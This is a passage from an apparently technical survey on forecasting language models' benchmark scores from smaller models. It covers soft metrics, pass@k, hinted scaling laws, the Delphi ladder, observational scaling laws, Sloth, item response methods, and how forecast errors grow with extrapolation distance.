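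No single soft metric seems to work everywhere. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, computed 80 of them on worked solutions, including how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions, and used each to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks. Even the best metric, chosen with hindsight, had an average rank correlation of only 0.62 with the models' actual scores. A learned combination of metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for Koh and colleagues' metric. These correlations measure how well a metric orders models from different families, so they give little indication of a forecast's error in percentage points.

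The forecaster must still convert the soft metric into accuracy, and small models that all score near zero don't reveal how the two are related. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the two-step forecast on Delphi with bits per byte, which is the loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. When they fitted both steps to the small models alone, the second step still meant fitting a sigmoid to near-zero scores. The method therefore forecast an accuracy close to zero at every larger size, and its error on the largest model was 16 to 24 points.

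### Many attempts at each question

Another way to raise near-zero scores is to let the model try each question many times. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 9.5% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* applies this idea to 128 GSM8K problems and checkpoints from Pythia, with k as high as 10,000. For each k, the researchers fitted

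−ln(pass@k) = E + a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is training compute. As k rose from 1 to 100, E fell from about 2 to about zero, leaving a pure power law. The exponent b rose from 0.12 for a single attempt to 0.33 at the high end of the range, so the pass rate responded more strongly to compute.

The single-attempt fit gives forecasters reason to be cautious, because a curve can describe weak models reasonably well and still have an implausible ceiling. Taken literally, a value of 2 for E means that no amount of compute could raise accuracy above e⁻², or about 14%, yet the largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on the same benchmark.

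Allowing more attempts per problem did not extend the range of the forecasts. The limit was about 100 times the compute of the largest fitted model with 1 or 100 attempts, and about 30 times with 10,000. Sampling also took a lot of compute, since 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems means generating at least 1.28 million answers per checkpoint.

Pass@k may not measure the ability the forecaster cares about. A program that guesses random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would solve about 63% of AIME problems at least once in 1,000 attempts. When van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam by pass@50, the ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking by average accuracy. On AIME, the two rankings were identical. A forecaster who uses pass@k should therefore check, with models above the floor, that it rises with average accuracy.

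### Fine-tuning on the task

A developer can also fine-tune the small models on examples of the task. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on different amounts of task data and fitted a law relating the amount of data to the results. The method requires a training set for the task and several training runs for each model, and it assumes that the effect of fine-tuning on the ability changes regularly with model size.

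Koh and colleagues tested a version of this method by fine-tuning checkpoints of the 1B model before measuring accuracy. Of the measures they compared, fine-tuned accuracy and ordinary accuracy were the two least useful for predicting the larger models' scores. This does not contradict the success Snell and colleagues reported, because the 13B model is well beyond the factor of four they covered. Together, the results suggest that fine-tuning is mainly useful when the target is only slightly larger than the models in the fit.

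### The Delphi forecasts

If a forecaster cannot determine how a soft metric relates to accuracy from a family's own models, they can take that relationship from models outside the family. Marin did this for Delphi, as described in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (Will Held and the Marin Community, 2026).

Delphi uses one recipe for every compute budget from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. According to Marin, all the models share the Qwen3 architecture and the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and a fixed rule sets the learning rate for longer runs. At the smaller budgets, Marin trained models of several sizes with the same compute, which shows how best to divide it between parameters and tokens. One model at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and,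 according to its model card, was trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter.

Marin published a loss forecast in advance that came within 0.2% at about 300 times the compute, but a carefully built ladder does not guarantee a forecast that accurate. *Meta Models* reports average errors on seven Delphi runs beyond the fitted range, which were 0.018 for Marin's loss forecasts and 0.149 for a Chinchilla law fitted to the small runs.

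Marin's forecasts for a later run were less accurate. Marin fitted a law to four smaller runs and used it to forecast the loss at successive points in the new run's training. The average error over 14 of these points was 0.058. Marin's public log marked the run as crashed about 15% of the way through, so this comparison does not test a forecast of the final loss.

Benchmark scores were harder to forecast than loss because the Delphi models score near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs. Marin therefore forecast MMLU, HumanEval and GM8K scores in two steps. It first forecast a soft metric, using the log probability of each option for multiple-choice questions and bits per byte for tasks with written answers. It then converted that metric into a score with a sigmoid fitted to outside models. The released models that Marin tested alongside Delphi include some from the Qwen3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo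 2 families.

This step assumes that a Delphi model and an outside model with the same bits per byte will also have the same accuracy. The assumption could fail if, for example, the outside developers had trained their models on more text in the style of the benchmark. Like Xu and colleagues' method, this step also requires outside models about as strong as the target, which a developer training the strongest model yet would not have.

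When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the procedure with Marin's eleven outside models, the sigmoid fitted well, but the forecasts were poor when the fit included only the smaller Delphi models. The error came from the first step's predictions of bits per byte, and the sigmoid magnified it because the largest Delphi model is near the curve's steepest part. The success of the loss forecast is therefore weak evidence that the same ladder can forecast GSM8K accuracy.

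### Hinted scaling laws

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues proposed making the benchmark easier in small steps until even the weakest models score above zero. They gave the models hints, measured how accuracy depends on hint size and model scale, and used this to predict what a larger model would score with no hint. They used three kinds of hint, each with a level H that is zero on the original benchmark.

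- Truncation shows the model the beginning of a worked solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the model a random selection of the solution's words and hides the others behind placeholders. At H = 0.3 it sees 30% of the words.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the small model writes. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's logits, which here are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities.

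Suppose a small model gives two possible tokens logits of 2 and 1, so the first has a probability of 73%. The teacher gives them logits of 0 and 3. At H = 0.5, the combined logits are 2 and 2.5, and the first token's probability falls to 38%. As H grows, the teacher's logits increasingly outweigh the small model's, and that probability approaches zero.

The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Obtain a correct worked solution for every problem and remove the final answer, so the model can't simply copy it.
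2. Test each small model at many hint levels. For truncation and masking, the researchers used eleven levels, from 0 to 1.
3. Fit one formula to all the scores together.
4. Set the hint level to zero and the scale to that of the target, and read off the forecast.

The joint formula is

score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)), where z = b₁x + b₂H + b₃.

Here x is the logarithm of training compute or model size. A and B are the highest and lowest scores the curve approaches. F is a separate floor that keeps the score flat until the curve rises above it. All six numbers (F, A, B, b₁, b₂ and b₃) come from the fit.

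The formula assumes that a hint has the same effect as a fixed increase in scale. If b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 6, raising H by 0.1 adds 0.6 to z. Doubling the compute adds 0.3 to x, which also raises z by 0.6. The forecaster can therefore learn how scale affects accuracy from the easier versions of the benchmark and apply the result to the original version.

The measurements support this assumption fairly well. Every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7% on GSM8K when half of the solution's words were visible. Without hints, the models stayed near zero until 10²² FLOPs. The joint formula, fitted to whole families, had an average error of just over 3 points for masking and truncation. Separate curves for every model and hint level had errors of less than 2 points, but they needed 42 to 102 fitted numbers per family, compared with six for the joint formula.

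Making a benchmark easier helps only if it reveals differences between weak models. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the model's answer with the correct one some of the time. If this happens on 30% of attempts, every model with a true score of zero gets 30%, and the forecaster learns nothing new. Giving models a partial solution is useful because a slightly stronger model can make better use of it.

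### How well the hinted forecasts worked

For their main results, the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across the Delphi ladder and four post-trained families, the median error on the largest model was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the plain sigmoid. The hinted forecast was closer in 17 of 19 comparisons.

Averaging the masking and truncation forecasts may have helped by luck in some cases. In extrapolations beyond ten times the compute on Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation alone gave ones that were much too high. Averaging partly cancelled these errors, but a forecaster cannot count on this in a new family. Truncation is also less useful for very weak models. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution except the final answer.

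Logit mixing worked better on Delphi. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the teacher and put the worked solution in its prompt. The joint formula, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³-FLOP model to within 3 points. That model had 1,000 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit. The mean error across nine training sets was 3.3 points, and the largest was 6.6.

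This accuracy depended on averaging repeated training runs. With a single run at each compute budget, the mean error rose to 10.2 points, not much better than the plain sigmoid's 12 or 13. The researchers trained two more models at each of the seven smallest budgets and three at each of two new budgets. Together these runs took at most about 6% of the largest model's compute, so a developer could easily add them.

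Van Adrichem and colleagues also treated pass@k as a kind of hint, counting each doubling of the attempts as one more level. This generally improved on the plain sigmoid but did worse than the average of truncation and masking. The hints also need less testing than pass@k with a very large k. With eleven levels and ten attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, each kind of hint requires 6,600 answers per model.

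### Where hinting may fail

Hinting requires a correct worked solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues had frontier models write solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, kept those that reached the known answer, and had a model rewrite them to leave out the answer. They used only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they excluded questions for which they could not generate a correct solution. Human experts would have to write the solutions for a benchmark that no current model can solve.

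Logit mixing also requires a teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the small models. Outside Delphi, the researchers had to use a larger model from the same family as the teacher. In Qwen2.5, the smallest models were less confident, so they followed the teacher more closely and outscored larger models at some hint levels. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly corrected this and reduced the error for the 32B model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

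The researchers left some pairs of model family and benchmark out of their main results, including Qwen2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the 1.5B model scored 2.6% and the 32B model scored 2.4%. A good method should forecast no rise for that pair.

Delphi is the only controlled ladder among the five families, and it has only one target at 10²³ FLOPs on one benchmark. The evidence that hinting beats a plain sigmoid when the small models score near zero is fairly strong, but the typical error of 4.3 points could be quite different on another ladder.

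## Using other families when this one has few models

A family with four usable sizes, tested on 12 benchmarks, provides 48 scores. Fitting a separate sigmoid to each benchmark, with a free slope, intercept, floor and ceiling, also requires estimating 48 values, which leaves no extra data to average out the noise. Some families have even fewer models. Llama 3 came out in 2024 with only two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, so a researcher who holds back the 70B model has only one model to fit, and a curve of any slope can pass through one point.

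Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that open model families usually come in three to five sizes, too few for reliable forecasts. They and others therefore also use scores from other families.

### From one curve for everyone to a curve for each family

Once the floor and ceiling are fixed, a sigmoid for one benchmark depends on z = k × log₁₀ C + m, with slope k and intercept m. The methods differ in how much they let k and m vary between families.

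- With one slope and one intercept for all families, every released model adds to the fit. But two models with the same compute get the same forecast, however different their training data.
- With a slope and an intercept for each family, the curve can follow any family, but it needs several models from that family.
- With a shared slope and a separate intercept for each family, some families can score higher than others at the same compute, but ten times more compute raises z by the same amount in all of them. One small model is then enough to set the family's intercept.

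David Owen of the research group Epoch AI tested the single curve on 36 models of 11 architectures, as summarised in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). Owen used existing scaling laws to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then converted that loss to the compute needed to reach it if the compute were split optimally between parameters and training tokens. He fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the models with less compute and used it to forecast the scores of those with more.

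Forecasts of average scores on BIG-bench and MMLU had a mean error of 6 points across a tenfold increase in compute. The method worked only if some of the fitted models had already made progress on the benchmark. Individual BIG-bench tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger errors.

A single curve is suited to forecasts for the whole field, such as the typical score of models trained with ten times more compute. It can be far off for a particular family because it doesn't account for differences in the quality of training recipes.

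### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues looked for what families have in common even when they differ in how efficiently they use compute. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum is roughly a general average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Ruan and colleagues treat the three sums as measures of capability.

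Within a family, each capability S rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = a × log C + b.

For the general capability, R² was above 0.9 within families. Both a and b vary by family, so the method allows for training recipes that get more out of the same compute. The method then models the score on another task as a sigmoid of the capabilities. This sigmoid is the same for all families, so a forecaster can fit it to dozens of models instead of three or four.

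To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the sigmoids to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and tested them on 30 that used more. On BIG-bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, forecasts from capabilities were much more accurate than forecasts from compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. They also used weaker models to forecast GPT-4's score on two benchmarks for AI agents.

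In these tests, however, they calculated the large model's capabilities from its own scores on the standard benchmarks. The split by compute therefore shows that the relation between standard benchmarks and a new task still holds for stronger models, but not that anyone could have forecast those models' scores before training. A developer with a finished 70B model could use the method to estimate its score on an expensive agent benchmark from a few cheap tests. Setting this up takes fairly little testing, because 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

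If the 70B model does not exist yet, the developer has to forecast its capabilities from compute, which requires knowing a and b for the family. Estimating both takes several models, so the shortage of models is a problem again.

### How Sloth works

Sloth, the method of Polo and colleagues, is a way around this. It shares the slopes among all families and leaves each family only its own intercepts. It also describes models by a few underlying skills, θ, but estimates them together with the scaling law instead of calculating them from the scores beforehand. Each skill follows

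θ = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t),

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. Only α, the intercept, belongs to the family. It absorbs whatever raises or lowers the skill at every size, such as better data or post-training.

If β₁ and β₂ were equal and β₃ were zero, only total compute would matter. With separate terms for size and tokens, a small model with long training can have a different predicted score from a large model with short training, even if both used the same compute. The last term, the interaction, makes the slope for log s equal to β₁ + β₃ log t, so the benefit of size depends on the amount of training text. Polo and colleagues added it after plotting scores on MMLU-Pro and BBH. On both benchmarks, scores rose steeply with size for the Qwen2 models but hardly at all for the Pythia models, which were trained on much less text.

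With three skills, the score on a benchmark is

score = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + b).

Here γ is the floor, b sets how hard the benchmark is, and the three loadings λ set how much the score depends on each skill. All of these are the same for every family. The function σ is either an ordinary sigmoid or a rising curve that a small neural network learns for each benchmark. A learned curve can level off early, so other families also help estimate the ceiling.

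One small model can be enough because a new family adds only three unknown numbers, its intercepts for the three skills. A model tested on 12 benchmarks gives 12 scores for estimating them. If every benchmark had a separate curve with a shared slope, the new family would add 12 unknown intercepts, each estimated from a single score. For 30 families and 12 benchmarks, Polo and colleagues' formulas give 159 numbers to fit for Sloth and 396 for the separate curves, not counting the networks that learn σ.

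The fit uses all the models in all the families at once. A program adjusts its parameters until the calculated scores are close to the actual ones, as measured by the Huber loss, which penalises large misses less heavily than squared error does, so a few odd scores have limited influence. Different starting values can lead to different solutions, so it is worth running the fit several times. Each run takes seconds on a laptop.

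Polo and colleagues named the three skills after looking at the loadings. "Reasoning" has loadings of about 3.4 on GSM8K and on the hardest MATH problems, but only 0.5 on HellaSwag. "Knowledge" matters for HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to). "Instruction following" matters mainly for IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as including a given keyword. In their fit, reasoning depends mostly on model size, while knowledge depends on both model size and the number of training tokens.

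Using these slopes to plan a training run would be risky because they come from models that developers chose to release, not from a controlled experiment. Under the fitted law, the best use of 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs is a 31-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens for reasoning, but a 370-million-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. Both token counts lie at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, which suggests that the optimum without those limits would be even more extreme.

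### How accurate Sloth's forecasts were

The test covered models from 30 families and 12 benchmarks from two versions of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. For one family at a time, Polo and colleagues hid every model except the smallest. They fitted each method to that model and the other families, with the exclusions against leakage described earlier, and then forecast the hidden models' scores.

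The table gives the mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for the 11 test families with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Llama 3 has only two sizes, so its column shows the error in forecasting the 70B model from the 8B. Meta trained both on the same number of tokens, so the extrapolation ratio is 8.75 in both size and compute, as in the opening example. Each method with skills or components uses three.

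| Method | What the family has of its own | All 11 families | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve in compute, as in Owen's work | Nothing | 6.1 | 14.4 |
| Shared slope in compute | One intercept per benchmark | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Size and tokens as separate terms | One intercept per benchmark | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Ruan and colleagues' components, forecast from compute | One intercept per component | 5.6 | 6.3 |
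| Sloth with an ordinary sigmoid | One intercept per skill | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Sloth with a learned curve | One intercept per skill | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Most of the improvement for Llama 3 came from the family's own intercept, which reduced the error from 14.4 points to 3.9. Polo and colleagues' more elaborate method reduced it by only another 0.2. *Skilling laws* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the same work, reported an average error of 3.5 points for larger models such as Llama 3 70B. That matches the average over all families in the later paper, where errors for single families ranged from 1.3 to 7.6 points.

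Sloth's advantage over a plain shared slope also depends on choosing the right number of skills. Its average error was 4.2 points with two skills and 4.1 with four, no better than the shared slope. The researchers used three skills in their later analyses because that version had the lowest test error, but a forecaster would have to choose before knowing the larger model's scores. When they fitted the two leaderboards separately, Sloth with at least two skills had a lower average error than the shared slope every time, usually by less than a point. The improvement seems real but small, and it does not extend to every benchmark. On GSM8K, in the older leaderboard, Sloth with three skills had an error of 6.3 points, compared with 5.7 for the shared slope.

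Giving a family its own slope as well made the forecasts much worse when only two of its models were available. In a second experiment, Polo and colleagues kept the two smallest models of each test family and fitted a separate slope and intercept for each benchmark. The average error was 9.4 points on the older leaderboard, compared with 4.2 for Sloth with three skills, and 11.9 on the newer one, compared with 3.6. On the hardest MATH problems, the average error of the separate fits was 26.6 points. A line through two noisy points can be much too steep or too flat, and extending it to larger models increases the error.

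Sloth can also predict the capabilities that observational scaling laws use as inputs. Polo and colleagues forecast the skills of Llama 3 70B without using any of its scores, then converted them into a HumanEval score with a curve fitted to other models. The forecasts for the base and instruction-tuned versions were reasonably close to the actual scores. This method can forecast scores on a benchmark that few models have been tested on, although errors in the predicted skills carry over into the forecast score.

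### Borrowing the difficulty of questions

Truong and colleagues' *Item Response Scaling Laws* estimates each question's difficulty, rather than a slope, from other models' answers. The family's own models are then needed only to fit the line that relates ability to compute.

Knowing the questions' difficulties also means that a model can be tested on fewer of them. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the question that will add the most information. A question that the model is almost certain to get right or wrong adds little. Truong and colleagues also use the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which is more informative than whether the answer was right. Without these methods, accuracy on 50 random questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true score is 50%.

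In a test on DataDecide, they estimated the question values from models trained on five of its 25 data recipes, then used 50 questions per benchmark to measure models trained on the other 20. The task was to extrapolate from smaller models to predict which of two recipes would give the better 1-billion-parameter model.

The method ranked the recipes about as well as the best conventional scaling law on MMLU and the two ARC benchmarks. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa, but found no useful trend on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag or WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this failure to the questions in those three benchmarks being too similar in difficulty, which leaves little to gain from choosing between them. The standard deviation of question difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge.

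An ability estimated on one benchmark can also help forecast scores on a harder one that measures the same thing. Abilities estimated from ARC-Easy gave good forecasts of how ARC-Challenge scores would rise, without using any of the models' answers to the harder questions. This could help when small models score near the floor on the harder test.

Using only fifty questions reduces the testing needed but does not add models to the family. DataDecide has 14 sizes for each recipe and many checkpoints, so the experiment shows little about a family with three finished models, whose ability line would still be fitted to three points. The recipes also differ mainly in their data, and question difficulties may transfer less well between models from different developers. A new benchmark has no earlier answers from which to estimate difficulties, and Truong and colleagues warn that difficulties measured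 under one test setup may not hold under another.

### When a family has a different slope

Forecasting from a single small model depends on its family having the same slope as other families. Suppose scores have a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, and z rises by 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute in most families. An 8B model in a new family scores 40%, so its z is ln(40 / 60) = −0.41. A 70B model trained on the same number of tokens uses 8.75 times the compute, and log₁₀ 8.75 is 0.94. The shared slope gives z = −0.41 + 1.2 × 0.94 = 0.72, or a forecast score of 67%.

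The table shows the true scores if the family's own slope is 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6.

| Family's true slope | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24% | 32% | 40% | 59% |
| 1.2 (same as the others) | 18% | 29% | 40% | 67% |
| 1.6 | 14% | 25% | 40% | 75% |

If the true slope is 0.8 or 1.6, the forecast of 67% is off by 8 or 9 points. The 8B model scores 40% under all three slopes, so its score can't be used to tell which slope is right. Testing it on more questions or benchmarks doesn't help. Sloth uses a model's 12 scores to estimate how strong it is at its own size, but those scores don't show how quickly the family improves with size.

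Slopes can differ between families for several reasons. Sloth's interaction term accounts for one of them, the amount of training text. It does not account for a developer distilling only the small models, which flattens the line, or improving the data only for the large ones. A family intercept cannot correct for either, because it raises or lowers the whole line.

Pythia may be a real example. On the older leaderboard, with only the 70-million-parameter model in the fit, Sloth's error for the rest of the family was 7.2 to 7.7 points, depending on the number of skills, compared with 2.6 for the single curve for all families. The interaction term should have helped with a family trained on so little text, but it was not enough. The slope may not be the only cause, because such a small model probably scores near chance on most of these tests and so gives a poor estimate of the intercept too.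 The largest Pythia model is also about 170 times as large as the one in the fit, so even a small error in the slope makes a sizable difference to its predicted scores.

A second model gives more information about the slope when it is further in size from the first, provided that the smaller of the two scores clearly above the floor. With 500 questions, a slope calculated from the 3B and 8B models in the example has a standard error of about 0.3, not much less than the difference of 0.4 between the rows of the table. With the 1B and 8B models, the standard error falls to about 0.16.

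A forecaster does not have to choose between the shared slope and the family's own. A standard statistical compromise is a weighted average of the two, in which the weight on the family's own slope is

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across other families, and σ is the standard error of this family's slope. Suppose τ is 0.4, σ is 0.3, and the 3B and 8B models give a slope of 0.8. The weight is then 0.64, the combined slope is about 0.94, and the forecast for the 70B model is 62%. If the true slope is 0.8, the error is about 3 points instead of 9. As the family gains models, σ shrinks and the forecast relies more on the family's own scores. Polo and colleagues compared only fully shared slopes with fully separate ones, so how much this compromise would improve on Sloth is unknown.

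With only one model, the forecaster can still show how much the forecast depends on the borrowed slope. They can fit a separate slope to each of several families that have many sizes and comparable training recipes, then repeat the forecast with a low and a high slope from that set. In the example, slopes of 0.8 and 1.6 give a range of 59% to 75%, which shows the uncertainty in the slope better than a single forecast of 67%.

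## How errors grow with the distance in size

An error in a fitted line's slope causes a larger forecast error the further the forecaster extends the line. A forecast for a much larger model can miss for three reasons. The small models' measured scores contain noise, though more test questions and training runs reduce it. The formula may be wrong, in which case the forecast misses even if every score is exact. Or the trend itself may change at some size beyond the largest fitted model, and the small models' scores may show no sign of the change.

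### Noise in the measured scores

When the forecast comes from a straight line, simple algebra gives the effect of noise. Let x be the logarithm of model size or compute, and z the logit, the converted score that turns a sigmoid into a line. With K models in the fit, the forecast at the target's x, written x*, is a weighted sum of the K measured logits. Lourie and colleagues, who worked on loss, give the weight of model j:

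hⱼ = 1/K + (x* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / S, where S = Σ(xₖ − x̄)².

Here x̄ is the average x of the fitted models. If model j's logit has a standard error of σⱼ, and the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the forecast logit is

√(Σ hⱼ² σⱼ²).

Only the second part of the weight depends on the target, and it grows by the same amount with every further tenfold increase in size.

The invented family from the section on fitting curves has four models, which score 12%, 20%, 31% and 45%. The table shows their weights if each model answers 500 questions.

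| Model | Standard error of its score (points) | Weight in the 50B forecast | Weight in the 500B forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5 | −0.50 | −1.10 |
| 1.6B | 1.8 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 5B | 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 16B | 2.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Errors in the scores of the smallest and largest models used in the fit change the forecast most. If the 16B model's score is one standard error too high, the 500B forecast rises by about 2 points. If the 0.5B model's score is one standard error too low, the forecast also rises by about 2 points, because the line becomes steeper. If the 1.6B model's score is off by one standard error, the forecast changes by only 0.3 points.

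With a ceiling of 100%, the standard error of the forecast logit is 0.12 at 50B and 0.22 at 500B. Both correspond to about 3 percentage points, because the sigmoid is flatter near 83% than near 60%. A forecast close to the ceiling can therefore look precise in percentage points even when the fitted line is quite uncertain.

These figures include only the error that comes from which questions are on the test. Scores also vary between training runs with different random seeds, as the repeated Delphi runs showed. If this variation adds a standard deviation of 2 points to each model's score, the standard error at 500B rises from 3 points to almost 5. Adding test questions does not reduce this variation, so the forecaster needs more training runs, which outsiders usually cannot carry out.

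### Badly tuned small models

Small models can also score too low because their developer did not find good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as learning rate and batch size. Lourie and colleagues trained hundreds of small models with random hyperparameters and used the best result at each size to forecast the loss of larger models, up to 268 million parameters.

With 4 settings per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16, none could be fitted reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. Only 256 settings per size gave an accurate forecast.

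The smallest models needed the most searching to find good settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 73% chance of finding such a setting for the larger model and a 28% chance for the smaller one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

If the smallest models are the worst tuned, their scores are too low, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast for the large model too high. In the invented family, if poor tuning had lowered the 0.5B model's score from 12% to 10%, the 500B forecast would have risen from 83% to 86%.

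A developer may not need 256 runs at every size, because that many runs suits a random search over a wide range. Videau and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size with a published rule, and their best formula had an average error of only 0.33% on loss inside the fitted range. Outsiders rarely know how carefully the developer of a released family tuned each size.

### When the formula is wrong

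More data of the same kind can't correct a wrong formula. In the invented family, changing the formula's ceiling from 100% to 80% lowers the 500B forecast by about 11 points. If each model answered 5,000 questions instead of 500, the standard error from the test would fall from 3 points to 1, but the two forecasts would still differ by about 11 points.

In forecasts of loss, the irreducible loss E, the level at which the curve flattens out, causes a similar problem because small models' losses are far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther out because the estimates of E varied greatly. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show with synthetic data that a forecast's error band widens with distance even when E is known. Estimating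 E adds to that uncertainty.

Uncertainty about E can reverse the choice between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. The design that did worse at every tested size appeared to overtake the other at some larger size when each had its own E, but not when they shared one. The researchers therefore advise comparing designs at sizes close to those tested, where the fitted laws are most reliable.

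Two formulas can also disagree about E while fitting the same runs well. Videau and colleagues add one more number, k, to the Chinchilla law, which lets its terms for parameters and tokens interact:

L = E + (A/sᵅ + B/tᵝ)ᵏ.

Fitted to a public collection of 404 runs, the Chinchilla law gives an E of 0.45 and the new formula gives 0.03. A k below 1 makes the curve flatten more slowly, so the new formula can fit the same bend with a lower E. None of the runs was large enough to show which value is right, and the researchers do not conclude that loss can fall almost to zero.

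The accuracy of the forecasts depended on the formula. The researchers held back the 112 runs that used the most compute for their ratio of tokens to parameters. The average error in loss on these runs was 2.34% for the Chinchilla law, 0.80% for Farseer (an earlier formula with nine fitted numbers), and 0.60% for the new formula, which has six. Fitting a separate power law for each ratio gave an error of 0.99%.

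The new formula's advantage is less clear at greater distances. On three of the researchers' own runs that were beyond the fitted range in both parameters and tokens, the formula's error was 0.70%, compared with 5.17% for the Chinchilla law. On seven such runs connected with the public collection, the errors were almost the same, at 2.31% and 2.46%.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested six formulas on nine sets of runs, five of them from published studies of language models. Like Videau and colleagues, they forecast loss and found that their own formula beat the Chinchilla law, in their case on the most expensive runs in all five language-model studies. They did not test Videau and colleagues' formula, so neither study shows which of the two new formulas is better. The smallest set had 35 runs, only four of them held back. The error of Bryant and Liu's formula on that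 set was typically 1.4%, but it ranged from 0.5% to about 9% when they refitted the formula to random resamples of the runs. A difference of one percentage point between formulas therefore means little on a set that small.

A more flexible formula can forecast worse when it has to be fitted to a few runs, because every additional number to estimate is another chance to fit noise. In one of Videau and colleagues' tests, on runs with more tokens than any in the fit, the nine-number formula had about twice the Chinchilla law's error. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that taking more relevant quantities into account can only improve a forecast or leave it unchanged, which is true if the forecaster already knows how those quantities affect the result.

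*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking the residuals, the differences between the fitted and actual values, for signs that the formula is wrong. Noise scatters residuals at random, but a wrong formula can leave a pattern. For example, the Chinchilla law's predictions were accurate in the middle of the public collection but too high at some corners and too low at others. With only four or five models, a pattern can easily be chance, and a formula with the wrong ceiling may still leave residuals close to zero.

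### When the trend itself changes

A broken power law allows for a real change in the trend. It follows one slope up to a certain scale and another beyond it. With a single break, a common version is

y = a + b × C⁻ᶜ × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−gf).

Here y is the loss or error rate, C is compute, d is the location of the break and f sets how gradual the break is. When C is well below d, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c. When C is well above d, the exponent is c + g.

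This formula can describe a break within the range of the data but can't predict one beyond it. Suppose f is 0.25 and g is 0.3. At a tenth of the compute where the break occurs, the last factor differs from 1 by less than a thousandth of a percent. At ten times that compute, it halves the part of y above a. If all the fitted models lie well below the break, d, f and g have no visible effect on the fit, so the fitting program can return almost any values for them. Bryant and Liu also note that such formulas fit the location of breaks and do not predict it.

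In the invented family, the logit rises by 1.19 with every tenfold increase in size. If that rate halved beyond 50B, the 500B model would score 73% instead of 83%, but the four small models' scores would not change.

The parameters that describe a break also make the forecast less stable. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their accuracy forecasts with different compute limits on the models used for the fit. On most benchmarks, the error of their simple law stayed fairly low at every limit, while the error of a broken power law varied more, though the broken law was still better in some cases.

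#### GPT-4: a success and a reversal

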